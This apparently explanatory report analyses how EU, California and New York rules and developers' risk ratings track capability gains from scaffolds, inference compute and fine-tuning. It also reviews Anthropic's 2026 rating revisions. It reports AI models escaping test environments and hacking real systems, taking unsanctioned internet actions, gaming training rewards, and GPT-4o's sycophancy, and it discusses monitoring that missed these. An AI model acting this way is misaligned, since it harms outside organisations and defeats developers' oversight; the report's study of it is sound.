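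By October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and had asked for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. If it does not, the AI Office may have little power over incidents that happen before release, even if those incidents provide evidence about models already on sale.

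### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, does not require the annual outside audits proposed in an earlier bill, SB 1047.

When a large developer deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The California Legislature left each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Heron's April update might count as substantial.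 The agent product and the larger computing budget left the weights unchanged, so the developer could probably write a definition that excluded both. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that violates its own framework, but a vague definition makes the framework hard to violate.

Unlike the EU's Model Reports, SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The schedule applies to summaries, not new assessments, so a company that had not reassessed its internal models since its last summary would seem to have nothing new to send. The public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request.

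Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result. If an AI agent carried out a cyberattack that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage, the attack would generally count only if the model had also deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Under the EU's Code, developers could have to report either event within five days.

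SB 53 does not require a developer to redo its risk assessment after an incident. The developer may amend its incident report if it learns more, but does not have to. A large developer must describe in its framework how it responds to incidents, so if it promises a new assessment there, it must carry one out. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This may deter a company from repeating an old rating it no longer believes, but does not clearly require it to publish a new one.

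New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), also leaves large developers to decide what counts as a substantial modification. But a company needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. Developers also have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred.

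According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the original RAISE Act required annual safety reviews. The amended text requires a company to review its framework annually, which could leave its assessments of particular models unreviewed. However, Wiley points out that the new state office can make rules on what information companies must provide after a critical incident. The office could use this power to ask how the incident had changed the developer's risk assessment.

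Neither state's law deals well with improvements that other companies make to a developer's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act does not cover companies that only build applications on someone else's model. If a start-up wrote a scaffold that made Heron far better at hacking, the start-up would have no duties under the Act, and Heron's developer would not have modified anything. Under the EU's Code, the same scaffold could oblige Heron's developer to update its Model Report.

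| | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to a released model | New assessment before launch if the change materially undermines the case for accepting the risk | Published summary if "substantially modified" | Same as California |
| Regular reports | Model Report every 6 months for the most capable models, with exemptions | Internal-use summaries every 3 months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Internal-use summaries every 3 months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
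| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| New assessment after an incident | Yes, if it materially undermines the case for accepting the risk | Only if the developer's framework promises one | Only if the developer's framework promises one |

Federal action could weaken both state laws. According to IAPP, a White House executive order is meant to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. The order does not repeal those laws, and SB 53 stops applying only to the extent that federal law overrides it. Congress could also add duties. Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. For incident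 reports only, officials in both states can already let developers follow a federal rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

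## How much can a model's risk change when no new model is released?

A released model can become far more capable without any new training run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this on hacking tasks by changing only how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) each model could use. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, using twenty times as many tokens let the best models reliably complete tasks that would take a skilled human about 14 hours, up from about 2. On a test of medical advice, extra tokens made almost no difference. The effect of a post-training enhancement therefore depends heavily on the task, and a developer can't assume it is small or large without measuring it.

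### How enhancements work

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights slightly, using examples that may be better than the original training data. For instance, standard cleaning of web text often strips out mathematical symbols, and researchers greatly improved one model's mathematics by training it further on scientific papers with formulas intact. A model can also write programming puzzles and solve them, then train on solutions that a computer has checked.

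Tools make up for what a model does badly or cannot do. A calculator prevents arithmetic slips, and a browser supplies facts from after training ended. Better prompts alone can also improve answers. If a user asks for step-by-step reasoning, the model writes down intermediate results and can build on them.

A scaffold is a program that repeatedly calls the model, carries out the actions the model chooses and feeds back the results. With a scaffold, a model that can only produce text can work through a long task and correct its mistakes. A developer or user can also pay for more computing power per answer, either for one long attempt or for many short ones from which a person or program picks the best.

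*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares such techniques using a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. An evaluator adds the enhancement to a model trained with an amount of computing *C* and records the new score, then estimates how much training computing, *C′*, a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score. The gain is *C′*/*C*. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement helped as much on that test as training with five times the computing would have.

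Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers. In one case, a small model with a verifier (a second model that picks the most promising of 100 answers) beat a model trained with 26 times as much compute. The verifier's gain was therefore equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. The table gives an example of each kind of enhancement.

| Enhancement | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training computing | Running cost |
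|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Scientific papers with formulas intact | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics tests | 10% | Unchanged |
| Tools | Calculator, search engine, calendar and others | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffold | An agent that explores several lines of attack | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
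| More computing per answer | Verifier picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the gains in the survey were above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Many more people can afford those amounts than can afford to train a frontier model.

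These figures are three years old and probably overstate the techniques' benefits. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method does best, and Davidson and colleagues got a much lower figure for step-by-step reasoning when they recalculated it with different models. Developers now train models to reason before answering, so the models' baseline performance already includes that gain. A gain on one test is also weak evidence of gains on others, whereas more training tends to improve performance broadly.

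### Why gains don't simply multiply

Suppose Heron's developer adds a tool with a gain of 5 and a better prompt with a gain of 3. If the two work independently, the combined gain is 5 × 3 = 15. That is well above the fourfold increase in effective compute that once required Anthropic to reassess a model, though the developer has done no new training run. In the example from Anthropic's current policy, effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a gain of 15 equals about 15 months of progress on the task (ln 15 / ln 9 ≈ 1.23 years).

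In practice the combined gain is often smaller, because two enhancements may correct the same mistakes. If Heron fails 40 problems out of 100, half of them through arithmetic slips, a calculator would fix those 20. Asking Heron each question many times and taking the most common answer might fix 15 of the same 20 on its own, but if Heron already has the calculator, those 15 are already fixed.

For example, AlphaCode's developers added six techniques to the programming system one after another, and Davidson and colleagues estimate a combined gain of about 6. If all six had contributed equally, each gain would have been only about 1.35. For one model size, the published success rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall but fell slightly at three of the six steps. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns generally diminish in this way, but found too few studies that measured enhancements both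 separately and together.

Enhancements can also reinforce each other. A browser is of limited use for a week-long task if the model loses the information it found on the first day, and memory is more useful when the model can gather information to store. A developer that has tested a tool and a scaffold separately therefore still doesn't know their combined effect.

### Changing only the scaffold

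Some of the largest differences come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. OpenAI was surprised by its GPT-5.6 Sol model's poor results and looked at how the test was run. The standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves as the record grew long.

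OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the model's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model also wrote a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, found an even larger difference for a later model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for both scaffolds at six levels of reasoning effort:

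| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapted scaffold was also cheaper at every effort level. The gains from the better scaffold and from higher effort overlapped. Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points with the standard scaffold but less than one point with the adapted one, partly because the model had almost no room left to improve. By 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed a later version, GPT-6.2, at 100%.

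ARC Prize reasonably keeps the standard scaffold so that every company's models are tested the same way, but a risk assessment has a different purpose. ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, already used both of the settings that the standard scaffold lacked, so the low scores understated what ordinary customers could do with the model. Evaluators call this an elicitation gap, the difference between what a test showed a model could do and what it can do when used as well as possible. Closing the gap changes the risk estimate even when the model and the way people use it have not changed.

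The effects on programming tests are smaller. The research group Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone moved scores on one such test by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, as The Decoder reported. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together in February 2026, the models it re-tested scored significantly higher, according to the changelog of its *SWE-bench Verified*.

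METR found no clear benefit from commercial scaffolds in a comparison published the same month. Its usual scaffolds are fairly simple, and critics suspected that commercial products would do much better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two products with its usual scaffolds on time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR repeatedly resampled its results and counted how often the commercial scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code did so for Claude Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did so for GPT-5 in only 14.5%.

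METR notes that companies mostly design these products for use with a person who checks in on the work. GPT-5 sometimes ended a fully automated test by offering to do more for a user who wasn't there. The ARC-AGI-3 scaffold, by contrast, had a defect that made learning very difficult. A new scaffold seems to matter most when the old one limited the model's performance, and evaluators may not discover that limit until they try another scaffold.

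Better scaffolds can also make an existing ability cheaper to use. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found cases in which a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. A test that measures only accuracy would show no change, but a criminal could now make about a hundred attempts for the previous price of one.

A model can also build its own scaffold. In one ARC-AGI-3 setup, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own code, and it produced maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A developer that tries to list every scaffold its customers might use will miss those the model builds during the task.

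### More computing per answer

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model can use, because long tests are expensive. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how much capability these limits hide. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same simple scaffold, token budgets well above the usual ones, and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. They ran every task ten times and, in half the runs, told the model whether each answer was right.

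Giving models ten times the usual token budget raised their scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by an average of 11.7 percentage points. The gain varied widely between models, and the researchers used only 12 problems. A much larger budget increase added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many subjects. But nearly doubling the budget on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro added only 0.3 points. Its usual limit was already generous, so the usual score was close to what this method could achieve. Scores on the medical test HealthBench improved just as little, even with more than 600 times the usual number of tokens.

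Hacking is among the skills that improve most when models can use more tokens. AISI and the security firm Irregular report in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that recent models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. An average attempt at the higher limit cost around $10. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the limit doubled.

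That pattern lets us estimate the effect of Heron's July update. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If Heron followed the same curve, its tenfold increase, or about 3.3 doublings, would raise its success rate from 5% to about 23%. If its developer had set a danger threshold of 20%, Heron would have been well below it in February and above it in July, with the same weights.

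Attackers can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts give a 64% chance that at least one will work (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model may fail for the same reason every time. The attacker must also be able to recognise success. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated answers added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it did not. A hacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked, but someone following a model's instructions in a laboratory may not know whether they have succeeded. Extra computing may therefore raise the risk from hacking more than the risk from biological weapons.

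Newer models generally make better use of a large token budget. AISI estimates that the time horizon for hacking has grown about 60% faster over the past year when measured at 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. Tests with a token limit that was adequate for last year's models may therefore substantially underestimate this year's. Old results may also become misleading as prices fall. If the price per token drops by 90%, the same money buys ten times as many tokens, even if the developer changes nothing.

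MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* argues that extra computing per answer brings diminishing returns and that the computing used in training still limits what a model can do. When each doubling of computing per answer adds the same number of points to a model's score, each further point costs more than the last. Ten doublings would raise the price of a $10 attempt to about $10,000, which would deter many criminals but probably not a government.

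### Abilities found late

A model can have an ability that nobody knows about until someone spends enough effort looking for it. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that McFadyen and colleagues date to April 2026, found a new attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the model took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find, develop and check the attack.

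The researcher working with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, using mathematical software and published papers. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems, and larger keys remained impractical to break.

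A second result depended on encouragement. Anthropic asked the same model to improve on the best known attacks against weakened versions of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its kind. At first the model would not seriously try because it considered the task impossible. A researcher then sent a message saying that models tended to assume this and needed "a good amount of prompting". The model rewrote its own scaffold to search for new ideas, and after several more days and a few more short messages, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. An evaluator who stopped after the first runs would have recorded that the model could not do the task.

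Proof that a model has an ability may come even later. The model developed the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to confirm because they could run it. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published both results on 28 July. An outsider relying on public evidence would have learned of these abilities more than three months after the model's April date, although anyone with the same access, money and patience might have found them sooner.

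Discoveries like these mainly change what people should believe about a model that hasn't changed. They also raise the risk itself, because other people learn that such attacks are possible, and lower it, because the designers of security systems learn what to avoid. Anthropic told HAWK's designers before it told the public, so the designers had some time to respond.

### Small updates and better safeguards

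Developers also change how a model behaves without making it more capable. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

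The product kept the same name throughout, although ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch, as Willison (2025) notes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. According to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a summary on a forum run by DeepLearning.AI, the sycophantic update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a limited trial with users. Some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt slightly off", but the company gave their impressions too little weight. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' feedback, which may have rewarded the model for telling people what they wanted to hear. A test of dangerous abilities would not have caught this problem, because the model had not gained any.

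Withdrawing the update lowered the risk as quickly as the update had raised it. Better safeguards can also lower risk. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic closed a gap in its protections, without changing a model, by extending its filters against biological weapons to contractors' chats. Developers can also watch for customers who are building dangerous tools on top of a model, and cut them off. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer that does this well can use a smaller safety margin when it tests for dangerous abilities, because it has a second chance to intervene.

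A strong safeguard can outweigh a large gain in ability. In the example above, Heron's chance of success at a hacking task rose from 5% to 23%. If the developer also introduced a filter that stopped four out of five such attempts, about 4.6% would succeed, slightly fewer than before. But that calculation holds only if the filter works equally well against people trying to get round it, and if attackers don't respond with more attempts. A developer that tested Heron's abilities but didn't re-test its filters wouldn't know whether the overall risk had gone up or down.

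Defenders can use enhancements too, though perhaps not to the same extent. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) calculated how completed runs by AI agents would have scored on smaller budgets. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, success rose with spending, although much more for some models than for others. On a test of investigating security incidents, the agents that spent the most did not necessarily do best, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a relatively low cost. If that pattern holds more widely, a larger computing budget for everyone would help attackers more reliably than it would help investigators.

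## How did published risk ratings move between releases in 2026?

Anthropic published risk ratings for its models in February 2026 and again in August, and in November it declared that it had met one of its own danger thresholds. Few developers have published a dated record like this, so Anthropic's is the best available evidence of how quickly a company revises its judgements. Three of its revisions had different causes: incidents during safety tests, a safeguard that had been missing for most of a year, and signs that AI was speeding up the company's own research.

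### The sequence of events

Much of the movement followed a series of incidents in the summer. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later, according to the dates given by Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's testing. All of these Claude tests ran without the models' usual safeguards against hacking, because the testers wanted to measure what the models could do.

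The table lists these incidents alongside the year's main documents. "Discovered" means when the company or the testers noticed the problem, which could be months after it happened.

| Event | Discovered | Disclosed | Rating changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first risk report under its current policy | – | February 2026 | Four starting ratings |
| Anthropic's update on alignment risk | – | April | No change |
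| Outside review of the February rating for automated research | – | 8 May | No change |
| OpenAI's models break out of a test environment | By 21 July | 21 July | 14 August, after Anthropic searched its own records |
| Three incidents with Claude models, the earliest in April | 23–30 July | 30 July | 14 August |
| Incident in AISI's tests of Mythos 5 | By 4 August | 4 August | 14 August |
| Filters against biological weapons missing from contractors' chats, May 2025 to April 2026 | Gap closed in April | 14 August | 14 August, backdated to February |
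| Fourth Claude incident, from January | August | 9 September | No separate change |
| Outside review of the August rating for misalignment | – | 20 October | No change |
| Outside estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed | 12 August–29 October | 5 November | 10 November, when Anthropic declared its threshold met |

### Misalignment: from "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". In August, it renamed the category "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and raised the rating to "low". A misaligned model acts in ways its developer would object to, rather than just making mistakes. The company attributed the change to recent incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

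Anthropic changed the rating soon after the disclosures, 24 days after OpenAI's announcement, 15 days after its own and 10 days after AISI's. Its policy would have let it leave the incidents out until the next report, because the coverage date fell eight days before the search began, but it took account of them anyway. Congress was asking questions by then, and Rep. Casar's office had sent the company a letter on 10 August, but a more defensive company might still have used the coverage date to leave the incidents out.

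The rating was slow to reflect the incidents. The earliest of the three took place in April, but nobody at Anthropic noticed it for about three months, and the rating didn't change for about four. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, that came to light later. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model on which the February report concentrated. When Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible", transcripts that nobody had checked already contained relevant evidence.

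Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident. It covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic relied on an AI agent to find the right transcripts, partly because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, and the agent missed a set. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. Rep. Casar's office had pressed the company on whether the first three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

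Anthropic had a report due by late August in any case, but the incidents changed what it put in that report. It knew about them only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. If OpenAI had waited until September to do so, the August report would probably have repeated the February rating, and readers could not have known that Anthropic had not looked for incidents.

#### Anthropic's reasons for the new rating

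In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a detailed newsletter about AI, goes through Anthropic's argument claim by claim. He reports that the company thought its claims supported a rating of "very low" but settled on "low" because it had become less certain. This reasoning is sound because when an argument concludes that a risk is tiny, most of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

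Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 1 in 10,000 if the argument holds and 1 in 100 if it fails. Someone who is 99% confident in the argument should put the overall risk at about 1 in 5,000 (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01). If the incidents reduce that confidence to 90%, the overall risk rises to about 1 in 900, more than five times higher, even though no incident refuted a specific step in the argument.

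Mowshowitz agrees with the rating of "low" but not with how Anthropic reached it. One of the company's eight claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low". In his reading, the argument therefore never supported an overall rating of "very low", because the total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts. He also doubts the company's confidence that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, since the company missed the summer's incidents until it went back to look for them.

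Anthropic has a partial answer to the second objection. Its monitoring mainly covered the use of AI agents inside the company. For evaluations, it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and in its post of 31 August it conceded that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The incidents therefore don't show that the monitors failed where they were running, though they do show that the company knew less about its models' behaviour than readers of its ratings might have assumed.

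The two ratings aren't quite comparable, either. Anthropic's February rating covered possible serious damage from a model's innocent mistakes. By Mowshowitz's account, the August definition excludes honest mistakes, which should have lowered the rating. On the other hand, the August report focused on Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, both more capable than February's Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the change to the incidents, but readers can't tell how much the incidents alone would have changed the rating.

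Some of the evidence was already known. In its preliminary investigation, Anthropic blamed two tendencies in its models: interpreting evidence so as to keep believing that a test was only a simulation, and being willing to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. It had described both in earlier system cards, but learned only in July that they could affect real organisations. A rating that had fully accounted for these tendencies would have needed less correction.

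The frequency of the incidents is also hard to express as a single rating. Anthropic's first search found 3 incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or 1 in 47,000. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and was testing one model on one challenge, whereas the first search covered several models and many tasks. An average across all tests would make such behaviour look extremely rare and hide the situations in which it is common.

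#### What Anthropic did before it changed the rating

Anthropic had been acting on related concerns since February, when it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to earn rewards without doing its training tasks properly. In April it began a freeze of about a month on changes to the tasks and simulated environments used in this kind of training, and flagged more than 10% of them for faults. The same month, its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

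None of this changed a published rating. That may have been right, because the measures that revealed a problem also reduced it. But the public rating in June was still the one from February, and readers could not tell from it that the company had put aside much of its other work in between.

#### METR's different route to the same rating

On 20 October, 97 days after the coverage date, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of the August rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic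 withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report, before Anthropic gave METR the broader access it announced in October. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its comments led to only minor changes.

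METR and Anthropic agreed on a rating of "low", but they might not agree on when to revise it. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough to do great harm, every jump in ability is a reason to reassess. If it is low because the models are well aligned and closely monitored, a jump in ability matters less, and evidence of a bad tendency or a gap in monitoring matters more. On METR's view, the rating could go out of date quite fast, because Anthropic's models are improving so quickly.

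### Biological weapons: a correction to February's rating

Anthropic's second revision concerned its published February rating for known types of chemical or biological weapon. That rating relied partly on the filters that had been missing from contractors' chats since May 2025. Anthropic had also said in February that it manually vetted users exempt from the filters. According to The Next Web, 133 million exchanges, or about 400,000 a day, went unfiltered before the company closed the gap in April 2026.

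Anthropic disclosed the gap on 14 August and retroactively raised the February rating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists published the next day, described this as a "quiet" change. It also reported that neither this rating nor the misalignment rating rose above "low".

The gap had been open for about nine months when Anthropic issued the February rating, and the mistaken rating then stood for almost six months. Anthropic closed the gap in April and disclosed it three and a half to four and a half months later, depending on the exact closing date. The company seems to have found the problem itself, and its reporting schedule determined when the public heard about it. Its policy allows it to save most changes in its safeguards for the next report.

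The company would have had a good reason to keep quiet while the filters were off, since attackers could have learned from an announcement where to go, but that reason was much weaker after April. In May, the company could have published a one-page correction without describing anything an attacker could still use. This would have taken little work, and customers, governments and outside researchers would not have spent the summer relying on a rating that the company may already have known was wrong.

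It is harder to say how much the gap added to the danger. The 133 million figure is a count of unfiltered conversations, not of attempts to make weapons, and contractors are easier to identify than members of the public. Anthropic also had other protections, such as training its models to refuse dangerous requests. These points make the modest change in the rating defensible. The basic mistake in the February assessment was to assume that the filters worked everywhere they were supposed to. Routinely measuring the share of traffic that passed through them would have exposed the gap in the first month.

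The actual risk presumably fell in April, when Anthropic turned the filters on, but the correction made the published judgement worse in August. Anyone who read the ratings as a running measure of risk would have thought the risk had risen. Anthropic backdated the correction, which at least made clear that it had been wrong about February, not that its models had become more dangerous over the summer.

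### Automated research: a threshold declared met in November

Anthropic's third revision was about AI that speeds up AI research. If models do much of the work of improving their successors, AI abilities may grow faster than safeguards or laws. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" because Opus 4.6 was far from fully automating it.

METR agreed with that rating on 8 May but thought Anthropic had not supported it. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model for its small sample and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative when it summarised the results. METR would probably have disagreed with "very low" based on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the rating because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests. The published report still relied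 on the weaker evidence from February.

METR's review prompted a correction to the public report's account of the survey, but not to the rating. METR expected Anthropic to make the correction in an updated version. A more important criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. That became the main issue within a few months.

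#### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of progress, and in August the company said it had not reached this point, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). But it was less confident than before. Axios quotes the company explaining that its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. Once a model passes nearly everything on a test, a better model scores about the same, so an unchanged score is very weak evidence about whether progress has sped up.

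The rating seems to have changed with little notice. It was "very low" in Anthropic's February table, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports it as "low" in August. Yet *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes it as staying at "low". The confusion is understandable, because Anthropic also wrote in February, just below the table, that it believed the risks were low in all four categories. If a careful reader can miss this change, the labels convey gradual changes poorly.

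Anthropic was also more definite in public than in private. It publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. From other numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

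Both descriptions were accurate, but a reader who knew only that the figure was below 2 could not tell whether it was 1.2 or 1.97. At 1.2 the threshold might be years away, but at 1.97 Anthropic might already have passed it without knowing.

#### METR's estimate

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on tests, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, along with its review of the August report. METR concluded that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but that Anthropic had understated the acceleration and might already have crossed its early-warning threshold by 15 July.

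Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR used an index that combines many tests into one score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Two possible reasons for the drop are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, and that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

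The central estimate of 1.9 was too uncertain to show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. Reading the confidence interval as a rough bell curve with a wider upper half gives about a 40% chance that the true figure exceeded 2. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Counting only that part would lower the estimate to about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). AP (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, which is a fair headline but omits that METR was measuring performance on well-specified tasks.

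Outsiders cannot check much of this and have to take the estimate largely on trust. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this protected information that could speed up its competitors, and publishing details of how AI accelerates research might indeed encourage the race that worries both organisations. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

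#### The securities filing

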